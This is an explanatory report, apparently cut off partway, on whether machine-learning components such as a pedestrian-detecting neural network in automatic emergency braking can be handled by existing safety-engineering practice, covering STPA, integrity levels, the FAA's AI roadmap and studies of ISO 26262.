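# Can machine learning components be fitted into existing systems-safety engineering?

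## How safety engineering works and what a learned component is

Safety engineering keeps the harm that a machine can do within limits that people accept. Engineers who work on the safety of aircraft, railways, reactors, medical devices and cars follow the same routine. They find out how the machine could hurt someone, decide how much of that risk to remove, build accordingly, and collect evidence that the measures work. They wrote most of this routine into standards before machine learning came into wide use. Machine learning produces software behaviour by fitting a mathematical model to data instead of having a programmer write the rules. An ML component is a part of a system that is made this way. Developers already put such components into vehicles, avionics and medical imaging, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the report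 of a US expert committee. The dispute is over whether the existing routine can accommodate these components or has to change.

### The braking example

Automatic emergency braking is a good test case because it is common and has few parts. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, will require it on new light vehicles under its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The rule describes sensors and subsystems that work together to detect an imminent crash, then apply the brakes if the driver has not, or add force if the driver has braked too gently.

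Suppose an automatic emergency braking system must stop for pedestrians. A camera high on the windscreen feeds images to a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which marks where pedestrians appear in each image. A radar behind the front emblem or grille provides a second way to detect them. Fundación MAPFRE's *AEB PEDESTRIAN* gives these as the usual sensor positions, and also lists laser sensors on some cars and readings from the pedals and steering wheel. Conventional software, written line by line, uses all these inputs to decide whether to brake, so the neural network is the only ML component.

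Automatic emergency braking systems vary in which sensors they use. The US government page *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking* describes systems that typically use cameras, with radar added on some. Designers also choose how to combine the two sensors. In a Volvo S60 system described on a Clemson University page, the radar detects an object and measures its distance, the camera identifies what kind of object it is, and the car brakes fully if both sensors confirm the object.

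### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

The usual starting point for basic safety terms is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and what chance there is of avoiding or limiting the harm. Tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context, and safety is freedom from any risk above that level.

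A safe system still carries some risk, and how much risk is tolerable changes over time and depends on how the system is used. The National Academies point out that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than anyone accepts in flying today, and that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* and found that they define "hazard" differently. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, counts only dangers caused by a malfunction, meaning that something departs from its design intent. The US military standard counts any condition that could lead to a mishap. An analyst using the narrower definition may overlook dangers that arise when parts interact badly although none of them has failed. ISO 21448, a companion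 standard for cars, now addresses this gap. The wider definition is more useful for the braking system, because a car closing on a pedestrian without braking is in a hazardous state whether the camera has broken, fog has hidden the person, or the network has given a wrong answer with all its hardware working.

Engineers call safety a system-level property because it depends on how parts, people and surroundings interact. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable, because it is less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even with thinner walls. Similarly, a pedestrian detector is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. How its accuracy affects people on the road depends on the radar, the braking software,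 the speed of the car and the driver.

### From hazard analysis to service

Safety engineering begins with hazard analysis, the systematic search for system states that can lead to harm and for their causes. A team working on the braking system would list at least two such states: the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path, and the car brakes hard for no reason with traffic close behind. NHTSA included tests for both in its rule. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team starts with a part, asks how it can fail, and traces each fault forward to its effects. In fault tree analysis, the team starts with a hazard and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Neither method guarantees a complete list of hazards and their causes.

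Risk assessment then ranks the hazards. Engineers commonly express the result as an integrity level, which states how much rigour a function or part requires, given the harm its failure could cause. A higher level typically brings more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on the design. General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4; the National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire flight controls. Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which rise from A to D, and aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), in which A is the strictest.

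The scales also differ in the factors they use. An ASIL depends on severity, exposure, and controllability, which is the chance that the driver or someone else can still avert the harm. Van Eikema Hommes gives an example involving adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. On a tightly curved exit ramp, the limits of the radar may keep the system from slowing in time, and the car may hit the vehicle in front. The severity is in the top class, but drivers are seldom in that situation, and the tables in the standard rate the loss of a driver aid as easy to control. For this scenario, the hazard therefore gets no ASIL and requires only ordinary quality management. (A worse scenario could still give the same hazard an ASIL, because the worst scenario determines the rating.) DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, sets the level by severity alone.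 Software does not fail at random as hardware does, and the DO-178C drafters held that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error in the same way.

Next the team chooses a measure against each hazard and turns the measures into safety requirements, first for the whole car and then for each part. After designers build to those requirements, verification checks that the system meets them. Validation checks that the system does what it is needed to do in use, since the requirements may be incomplete. For example, a car can meet every requirement and still fail to protect pedestrians who step out from between parked cars, if the requirements left them out. After release the maker monitors vehicles in service for faults and degradation, and documents every change.

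Engineers often draw the sequence as a V, hence the name V-model. Requirements run down the left arm, from vehicle to subsystem to part, and implementation sits at the bottom. Tests run up the right arm, from part to vehicle, each matched to the requirement at the same height on the left. The layout is meant to expose mistakes early, because an error in the requirements costs far more to fix once the product exists. Each test also needs a stated requirement to test against, which matters a good deal for learned components.

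In many industries the maker gathers the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "the braking system is acceptably safe on public roads", into narrower claims about each hazard and supports these with analyses, test reports and field data. The evidence covers both how the system has behaved and whether the team followed a sound process.

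The stated environment is called the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the braking system, these would include speed, road type, light and weather. Ford's *What is Pre-Collision Assist with Pedestrian Detection* tells customers that the system can detect pedestrians "but not in all conditions", and leaves the details to the owner's manual. A safety case doesn't cover what happens outside the ODD, so somebody or something has to keep the system inside it.

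### How a network learns, and why it has an error rate

The camera network comes into being by a different route from the rest of the car. Developers collect a large set of images and pay people to draw a box around every pedestrian. This is supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct answer, or label. Write the network as a function f whose adjustable values, its parameters, are θ. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

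L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here n is the number of images, x_i is one image, y_i is the set of boxes people drew on it, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between those boxes and the network's output. Missing a person or putting a box in the wrong place raises the penalty. An algorithm makes many small changes to the parameters to lower the total.

When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the parameters. From then on the network is a fixed function, so the same image gives the same output. Some systems keep learning in use, but this report covers the simpler case of a frozen component unless stated otherwise. To measure the frozen network's quality, developers run it on held-out data, which are labelled images not used in training. They then calculate the share of pedestrians the network missed and the rate at which it marked a pedestrian where there was none.

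Ordinary software also contains errors and is just as deterministic, but engineers can do more with an error once they find it. If the braking software miscalculates stopping distance above a certain speed, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it, and show from the code that the fault is gone. If the network misses a child in a dark raincoat, there is no faulty line to correct. All the parameters together produced the output, and engineers cannot yet inspect them to determine what the network treats as a pedestrian. Retraining with that image added may fix the miss, but it may also change the output on other images.

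Developers cannot simply train a network until it stops making errors. The National Academies explain that training rarely reaches zero loss, and that zero loss on the training images would still guarantee nothing about new ones. Developers can therefore report how often the network is wrong on a given collection of images, but they cannot list the occasions on which it will be wrong. The frozen network itself involves no chance, so the uncertainty lies in which images it will receive on the road.

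A held-out error rate therefore holds only for images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies distinguish three causes. The training data may cover part of the ODD poorly, so a car well inside its design conditions can still produce images unlike those in training. The data may come from simulation, which developers use for scenes too rare or dangerous to film, and simulated scenes differ from real ones. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital with many rural patients adopts an imaging model trained at a university hospital.

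A model's overall error rate can change with the mix of cases, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 1 per cent of common cases and 10 per cent of unusual ones. If one patient in ten is an unusual case, the overall error rate is 1.9 per cent. If half of them are, it is 5.5 per cent.

### Three degrees of change

Whether such a component fits into existing safety engineering depends on how much of the existing practice has to survive. Three possible answers often get run together:

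1. The same process with a new kind of part. Engineers treat the camera network as they would any part that sometimes gives a wrong output. They ask in the hazard analysis what follows when it misses a person, and they arrange the radar, the braking software and the limits on use accordingly. The V-model, the integrity levels and the safety case stay as they are.
2. The same system-level process with an added process for the ML component. The work on the whole car is unchanged, but the network gets a sequence of its own inside it. Someone specifies what the training images must contain, someone checks the labels, a separate team assembles the test data, and the results go into the car's safety case.
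3. A different life cycle. Development no longer ends at release. The maker collects unfamiliar scenes from cars in service, labels them, retrains the network and issues it again, and the safety case has to cover this loop as well as any one version of the product.

The absorption view is that existing practice can take in ML components without radical change, while the process-change view is that they require new steps, new evidence or a new life cycle. *Safety* advises treating models as unreliable components and designing the system around their mistakes, which is close to the absorption view. The National Academies are harder to place because they write that the V-model "needs to be changed" but keep its phases and add data work to each, which amounts to an added process. For systems in open environments, where unfamiliar things will keep appearing, they also call for an "outer loop"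 of detection, data collection and retraining, which is a different life cycle.

Adding a process for one component can seem modest to the person who manages the whole vehicle and drastic to the person who has to certify the component. Two engineers could therefore agree on every task and still disagree about whether the change is radical. The substantive disagreement is about what a team building the braking system would have to do or show beyond what existing practice requires.

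## The case that existing practice can absorb learned components

Engineers who hold the absorption view would ask the braking team for little that is new at the level of the whole car, because they think safety engineering never depended on trustworthy parts. In their view, the team has to know what the car must never do and arrange the parts to prevent it even when one of them gives a wrong output, and how each part was made matters much less.

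### Accidents in which no part failed

The view comes mainly from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT who wrote *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). One of the book's seven lessons, which Dobbe quotes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires. Leveson shows why reliability isn't necessary with the example of a gas tank that has thin walls and a relief valve, which is safer even though its walls are weaker.

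The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to show that reliability isn't sufficient for safety. The probe slowed its descent with a parachute and then with engines, which the software had to shut down the moment the probe landed. Sensitive sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Although this was expected, nobody wrote it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. However, the software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

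The sensors behaved as expected, the software met its requirements, and the engines obeyed the command. Making all three more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Slides from INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, distinguish accidents like this, in which no part fails, from part failures that endanger people and part failures that don't.

Leveson's remedy is to treat safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem", in a passage of her book that *System safety* (2018) reproduces. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as a set of controllers. Each controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and must keep it within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between two cars. A controller can be a computer, a driver or a regulator. In STAMP, an accident means that control was inadequate,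 and a broken part is only one possible reason.

An ML component that is sometimes wrong fits this model without strain. Nothing in it assumes that a person wrote the component's rules.

### The braking system under STPA

Leveson built a method of hazard analysis on STAMP and called it STPA, for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It has four steps.

In the first step, the braking team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave individual parts off this list. They treat "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard, and by the same rule "the network missed a pedestrian" should be left off too. The team might list one loss, death or injury to people inside or outside the car, and two hazards: the car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian, and the car brakes hard with traffic close behind and nothing in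 front. The team then rewrites each hazard as a constraint, for example that the car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians. It also adds constraints in case prevention fails. If the car gets too close, something must detect this and reduce the harm. The team does not yet decide what will do this, because an early choice can hide better ones.

The second step is to draw a diagram of what controls what. The driver and the braking software can both command the brakes, and the process they control is the car's motion. The camera network and the radar supply feedback, and the network appears on the diagram only through the information it delivers.

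In the third step, the team asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. Dobbe lists Leveson's four types of control error, and all four apply to the command to brake.

| Type of control error | Example in the braking system |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The software brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag with a lorry close behind |
| Missing action | The software does not brake for a pedestrian in the car's path |
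| Wrong timing | The software brakes when the car is already too close to stop |
| Wrong duration | The software releases the brakes before the pedestrian is clear |

Each row leads to a requirement, such as the latest moment braking may begin. The team would write the same requirement for a neural network, hand-coded detection rules, or a human lookout.

The team doesn't ask why a control error might happen until the fourth step. The central idea in this step is the process model, the controller's stored picture of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) diagrams the Mars Polar Lander failure this way. A false touchdown signal changes the process model to "on the ground", so the computer disables the thrusters and the lander falls. The braking system can fail in the same way. If the network wrongly reports an empty road, the software updates its process model to match and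 doesn't send a brake command, and the car hits someone.

The team then looks for everything that could cause each link. The network might miss the pedestrian, the braking software might discard a correct camera report because it conflicts with the radar data, or the driver's foot on the accelerator might cancel the braking. In the last two cases the network detected the pedestrian, so a better network would not have helped.

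How the detector was built therefore comes up late, as one cause among several. The team still cannot list the images on which the network will miss someone. An engineer who thinks existing practice can absorb learned components would reply that the team only needs to know that misses happen and to make sure that the car can cope with one.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others found and many more, in much less time and at much lower cost. They are the method's main teachers, and the evidence they point to is workshops at their own university, so the claim needs outside confirmation. Engineers already apply STPA to ML components. Crombie (2025) lists an image-processing system among its uses, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) teaches it for systems that incorporate AI. These examples show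 that STPA can be applied to ML components, but not how many hazards it finds in them.

### Older unreliable parts

Christian Kästner, a software engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts in his textbook chapter *Safety* that developers will ever make a model so reliable that nobody has to worry about its mistakes. He does not think they need to, since engineers can build safe systems from unreliable components. His methods include human oversight, actions that people can undo, limits imposed from outside the model, independent detection of mistakes, and containment, which stops one component's mistake from spreading to others. He calls these "classic safety-engineering techniques". *More Requirements to Understand Risks* (2025), a lecture in the course he teaches with Bogdan Vasilescu, combines the idea of models as unreliable components with STPA and fault trees.

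Kästner also thinks that much research on safe machine learning focuses on the wrong problem. Researchers put great effort into robustness, which means that a small change to an image, such as blur or a slight rotation, should not change the model's output. He counts this as reliability. A robustness check can help determine when a system should switch to a backup, but it does not show that the system is safe. He suggests borrowing from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a running system, by feeding the system wrong predictions. The braking team could make the network report an empty road on a test track and see whether the radar still stops the car.

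The argument from precedent is that engineers have long worked with components they cannot fully predict. Radars return false echoes, so designers filter the signal and compare it with other sensors. Brake pads wear at a rate that depends on the driver, so makers fit wear indicators and set inspection intervals. People are the strongest precedent, because nobody can write a specification for an air traffic controller's judgement or inspect it for faults.

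Air traffic control is very safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute this to a design that deliberately keeps its parts from affecting one another. The airspace has separate sectors, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one to the next. Aircraft stay far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone, and warning devices provide a further check. On the absorption view, a system that uses a pedestrian detector must likewise leave enough distance and time for something else to correct the detector's mistakes.

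Safety engineers can also argue that learned components are a poor reason to replace system safety, because the discipline arose to handle unproven technology. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), the nuclear, chemical and commercial aircraft industries kept risk down by changing their designs slowly. Defence and space programmes could not do that. They kept introducing unproven technology with few chances to test it, and developed system safety in response. Before that, on the Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s, each designer was responsible for the reliability of his own part, and nobody had specific responsibility for the safety of the whole.

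The analogy with air traffic control has a weakness. Dulac and colleagues themselves warn against drawing general lessons from organisations like this one, because such organisations run stable processes that their staff understand almost completely. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years when they wrote, but a detector that its maker retrains every few months has no such record of stability.

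Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, argues that AI developers are the ones who should change. He says they have yet to absorb the lessons safety engineers learned from decades of automation, and that no choice about the model alone can make an AI system safe. One of his examples is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system was not designed to recognise a crossing lorry, and that it let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe infers from these findings that two safety constraints were missing. The car must keep the driver from disengaging, and the vision system must either detect predictable situations such as a crossing lorry or operate only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

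That last option could rule out much of what manufacturers want to sell. System-safety reasoning can even lead to a ban. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* calls for a return to rigorous engineering in the systems that command nuclear weapons, and concludes that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited" in them. So a safety process can assess ML components without changing its steps and still reject most of them.

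### Putting a number on the braking system

The absorption view looks most attractive in a simple calculation. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an emergency, in which a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver does not react, comes up once in 1,000 driving hours. The camera path misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and so does the radar path. Either path can trigger the brakes by itself, and the two miss independently of each other. The rate at which the car fails to brake for a pedestrian is then

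r × p_camera × p_radar = 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

where r is the rate of emergencies and each p is the chance that a path misses. With the camera alone the rate would be 1 in 100,000 hours. To match the pair, a camera without a radar could miss only 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

This also gives a rough test of when existing practice can easily absorb a learned component. The team works backwards from the accident rate people will tolerate to the miss rate the network is allowed, given the rest of the system, and compares that with the miss rate developers can demonstrate. If the network is allowed 1 miss in 100 and demonstrably achieves 1 in 500, the team can treat it much like any other sensor. If it is allowed only 1 in 10,000, the whole safety argument depends on the network, so any doubt about how it was trained also weakens the case that the car is safe.

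An ML component suits this arithmetic better than ordinary software does. Leveson and Thomas object that failure probabilities make sense only for events that follow a random pattern, and that software and people do not. But a network's developers can measure its error rate on held-out images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group that included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, identifies two basic differences from classical software: data, not instructions, determine what an ML component does, and learned algorithms are stochastic, while classical ones are essentially deterministic. Once a network is frozen, the only randomness is in which images arrive, but that is enough for the calculation as long as the distribution of images does not change.

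The result of 1 in 10 million depends on several premises:

- The team has found the hazards. The figure covers a failure to brake for a pedestrian. It leaves out hard braking for no reason, and any danger that nobody thought of.
- The miss rates are stable. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10 at night, the rate for night driving is ten times higher.
- The two paths are independent. If the radar misses 1 in 10 of the pedestrians whom the camera has missed, the rate rises to 1 in a million, and showing that the paths do not share such weaknesses is hard.
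- Somebody can measure the miss rates, on enough realistic emergencies to trust the result.
- Either path is enough to stop the car. In the Volvo system that brakes fully only when both sensors confirm the object, a miss by either one prevents full braking. With the same numbers that happens in about 2 emergencies in 100, or once in 50,000 hours.

Designers have a reason to require both sensors to agree before the car brakes. If either can trigger the brakes, the car also brakes for the false alarms of both. A second detector reduces one hazard, either failing to brake or braking needlessly, and increases the other, so the team needs to calculate both.

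None of these premises is unique to machine learning, and engineers have been wrong about them before. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft's system for clearing smoke failed too, because the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered it. The example supports the absorption view by showing that unstable rates and hidden dependence are old problems that existing practice already deals with, but it also weakens that view, because existing practice sometimes gets them badly wrong even with a part as familiar as a battery.

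Leveson would support this argument only reluctantly. Dulac and colleagues, a group that includes her, rank redundancy and protection systems "among the least effective and the most costly approaches" to safe design. They mention the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted as an extra safety feature, broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They would rather remove the hazard, or loosen the connections between parts so that there is time for a mistake to die out. For the braking system, this might mean slowing the car wherever parked vehicles hide the pavement, so that a late detection still leaves room to stop.

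The absorption view has two versions, which imply different work for the braking team. In the first, the team estimates a failure rate for the network and multiplies it with the failure rates of other components. In the second, the team doesn't trust that calculation, so it designs the car to depend less on the network. The second version is safer while nobody knows how far to trust the failure rate, but it reduces performance, and fewer people want to drive a car that slows for every parked van.

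### The FAA's Roadmap

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The first of the roadmap's seven principles is to bring AI into aviation under existing requirements, processes and methods, "except where they are found to be inadequate". The FAA credits aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service, and wants AI to fit into that system.

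The second principle limits the work to safety and leaves out wider social questions about AI. The third is to avoid personifying AI. The FAA wants people to treat AI as a computer, because calling it a "copilot" blurs who is responsible, and responsibility has to stay with the designer.

The fourth principle separates "learned AI", which is frozen before use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. The FAA expects to handle learned AI within normal design approval. A maker may collect data in flight and retrain the component, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI may need new regulations, and the FAA leaves it to research for now.

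The FAA's remaining principles are to introduce AI in steps, to gain experience first where the risk is lower, and to use standards that industry has agreed on. AI can be used in small drones and experimental aircraft before scheduled passenger flights, and in functions whose failure would have only minor effects before critical ones.

Much of this is possible because the FAA's rules for aircraft systems are performance-based. A system must perform its intended function, and its maker must reduce the effects of any failure to an acceptable level, but the rules don't prescribe how. The FAA points out that the same rules were in force when software was first used in aircraft designs, and expects them to be adequate for learned AI too. This precedent is good support for keeping the rules, but weaker support for the claim that little has to change, because the aviation industry had to write detailed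 new guidance, now DO-178C, to show how software could meet them.

The FAA similarly concedes that conventional assurance techniques "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. In ordinary development, engineers derive each part's requirements from those of the system above it and can explain how the part's requirements satisfy the system's. They cannot do this for a trained network. The FAA's example is a neural network with thousands of weights, or parameters, and no one can trace any of them to a requirement for the aircraft. Failure mode and effects analysis is also harder to apply, because engineers may not be able to identify the ways a network can fail.

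The FAA therefore treats the trained network differently from the rest of the aircraft. Engineers can assign the component a development assurance level by the usual method, and the hardware and software that run the network can go through largely conventional development. But the FAA calls its existing software and hardware guidance "not adequate" for the network itself and plans supplementary guidance. In 2024 it thought methods for the most critical learned systems might take three to five years. It promised to update the document periodically, though no second version seems to have appeared.

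In terms of the three degrees of change, the FAA's approach keeps the system-level process and adds a process for the ML component. The FAA started from the principle of keeping what exists, but still found that it had to add to the step where engineers specify what the component must do.

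## The first objection: the task is too complex to specify

Engineers who hold the process-change view begin their case with the specification of the component, where the FAA had to add to existing practice. Developers mostly turn to machine learning when nobody can write the rule. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) says machine learning is attractive because it can perform tasks "otherwise infeasible using software programming approaches". A programmer can write down how to calculate a stopping distance, but nobody knows how to write down the steps for recognising a person from the pixels of a photograph, even though almost anyone can do it by looking. Developers therefore train a network on examples.

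A task too complex to specify breaks the V-model's chain of requirements, which runs from the hazard down to each component and gives every test something to check against. If the last requirement in the chain is "identify pedestrians", anyone can trace it up to the hazard, but a designer cannot derive a design from it, and a tester cannot use it to determine which outputs are correct.

### A requirement for "detect pedestrians"

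Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show how far a formal definition gets. Let F(I) be the correct answer, yes or no, to the question of whether image I contains a pedestrian. A sufficient condition S and a necessary condition N then satisfy

S(I) ⇒ F(I) = yes

F(I) = yes ⇒ N(I)

A complete definition of a pedestrian needs a single condition that is both sufficient and necessary. The paper's example of a sufficient condition, S, is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. Anything that meets S is a pedestrian, but some pedestrians fail it, such as a wheelchair user, a person with one arm or a person whose head is hidden behind something. The paper's example of a necessary condition, N, is an object less than 8 feet tall. Anything that fails N is not a pedestrian, but dogs, bins and bollards meet it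 and are not pedestrians either.

Loosening S doesn't help much. If the braking team accepts any part of a human outline, so as to include people half hidden by parked cars, the rule also accepts a footballer on a bus-shelter poster and a reflection in a shop window. It still misses a person in a bear costume, who has the wrong outline but for whom the car must stop. Salay and Czarnecki suggest excluding figures in shop windows, which may be mannequins, but then the rule must distinguish a figure behind the glass from a person walking past it. The poster satisfies even the original S, which they claim holds only with high likelihood. They also point out a "grounding problem" in that S defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms, torsos and heads, which nobody can fully define in pixels either.

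Another option is to define the task by its purpose. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) suggests that a perception component should detect "all and only the elements that impact control decisions", but concedes that it is unclear how to state this in a rigorous specification language.

In practice, engineers leave "pedestrian" undefined and set numerical limits on the component's performance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires that the box drawn around a pedestrian be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the ML component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, sets more limits. For objects that the radar puts less than 4 seconds from collision, the component must identify pedestrians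 with 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

A tester can check all of these if somebody has already marked the pedestrians in the test images. The definition of a pedestrian therefore still depends on the judgement of the people who mark them. The numbers are also averages, so a network could stay within the 7 per cent limit and miss every wheelchair user if few enough of them appear in the test images.

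### Two studies of the car standard

Researchers first studied what this meant for ISO 26262 using its 2011 edition. The standards have changed since, so the two main studies are best read as the history of the argument. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) looked for places where the standard should treat an ML component differently from other software, and found five, in two of its ten parts.

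Salay and colleagues recommend widening the definition of a hazard to cover harm from how people interact with a system, even when nothing has malfunctioned. Drivers who think an assistance system is smarter than it is may stop paying attention, and those who rely on it for a long time may lose the skill to step in.

The second area is faults. A training set, a network's layout or a learning algorithm can contain faults that ordinary programs don't have, and Salay and colleagues want the standard to require tools for finding them. But they think the existing failure analysis still applies, because the component fails as buggy software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. Their conclusion favours the absorption view and is more optimistic than the FAA's later position on failure mode and effects analysis.

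Their third area is the missing specification, a problem they credit Spanfelner and colleagues with raising in 2012. They say that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people seem to learn such categories partly from examples. They recommend different rules depending on whether engineers can specify a function completely. If engineers can, the standard can require conventional programming. Otherwise, it should require only a partial specification, along with a specification of the training set and measures of how well that set covers the possible inputs. At high integrity levels, they doubt that more data could ever bring the error rate low enough, so they would also require fault tolerance, such as a second recogniser trained on different data.

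The fourth area is how much of the system the network replaces. Salay and colleagues advise against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because these designs lack the separate components that the standard regulates.

Finally, the standard lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which concern individual components. About 40 per cent of those 34 do not apply to ML components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for two things has no meaning for a trained network. Some of the other techniques, such as testing at boundary values, carry over unchanged, while others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lower. Salay and colleagues propose restating each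 technique by its intent, so that a developer could meet the rule on variable names with any accepted way of making the implementation clearer.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement in the software part of the standard, assuming that ML is used only for individual components. They discuss only the requirements that ML affects and give no totals, but readers can count the entries in their summary table.

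| Verdict | Number | What the requirements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Applies or generally applies, sometimes with amendments | 7 | Checking the requirements, detecting and handling errors, design notation, component tests, the test environment, verification |
| Applies in part | 3 | Specifying software and components, deriving test cases |
| Does not apply directly, but a similar measure can replace it | 1 | How much of the code the tests exercise |
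| Does not apply, or generally does not | 3 | Choice of language, coding guidelines, source-code design principles |
| New requirement | 12 | Whether to use ML at all, data, choice of model and features, training, validation, reasons for test results |

In the software part, 14 existing requirements need comment, 12 new ones are needed, and the rest stays unchanged. This looks like the second of the three degrees of change, an added process for the ML component.

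However, a testing requirement can be judged to "generally apply" to machine learning even though almost no trained network could meet it. Salay and Czarnecki note that the standard treats every failed component test as serious, at every integrity level, because a programmer can eliminate any error on a known input. The standard allows hardware a very low failure rate but does not allow known test failures in software, and a trained network nearly always fails some tests.

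### The semantic gap and open worlds

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to write into its specification. The paper traces this gap to three causes. The system's surroundings are complex and unpredictable, the system itself is too, and designers are handing it decisions that people used to make, some of which called for interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law.

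The third cause is that carmakers never had to specify how to recognise a pedestrian, because the driver did it. When a car has no driver to fall back on, its specification has to cover what it does in every situation, including those where it cannot reach a completely safe state.

Burton and colleagues accept that matching a specification to people's intentions is an old problem, which engineers tackle with requirements reviews and field tests. They think the changing surroundings and the transfer of decisions make it much harder. With machine learning, developers can train a network on examples instead of writing rules, but Burton and colleagues caution that the developers still have to show that what the network learned matches what people wanted, without a specification to compare it with. A network might give an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In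 the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it might give 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign.

City streets also keep changing. Burton and colleagues expect new kinds of transport, and expect people to behave differently once automated cars are common. The National Academies call such surroundings open worlds, where a system will meet new kinds of object even inside its ODD. Suppose the braking team trained its network before electric scooters became common. A scooter rider stands upright, barely moves their legs and travels much faster than anyone on foot. The car would still be inside an ODD defined by speed, road type, light and weather, so checking the ODD would not reveal the change.

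The natural remedy is to have the system slow down when it detects a new object, but the National Academies warn that such detection will never work perfectly. A network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training task required. If a new object differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network represents it as something familiar. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee that it includes every kind of difference the system will encounter.

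### Whether machine learning is to blame

Suppose the braking team has programmers write the detector by hand instead of using machine learning. They choose rules about outlines, proportions and movement, then document, code and test them all. Every document in the V-model is in order, but if the rules leave out wheelchair users, the car still fails to stop for them.

The hand-coded detector has the same semantic gap as the network. The gap is between the written rules and what people want from the car, and verification cannot find it because verification only compares the code with the rules. The hand-coded detector may even look safer on paper because its specification is complete, even though it specifies the wrong thing.

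Salay and Czarnecki's own figures support this reading. They estimate how each of two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the inability to interpret the trained model, affects the verification and testing methods in the standard. They count a recommended method once and a highly recommended one twice, then average the results over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Share of verification methods left | Share of testing methods left |
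|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

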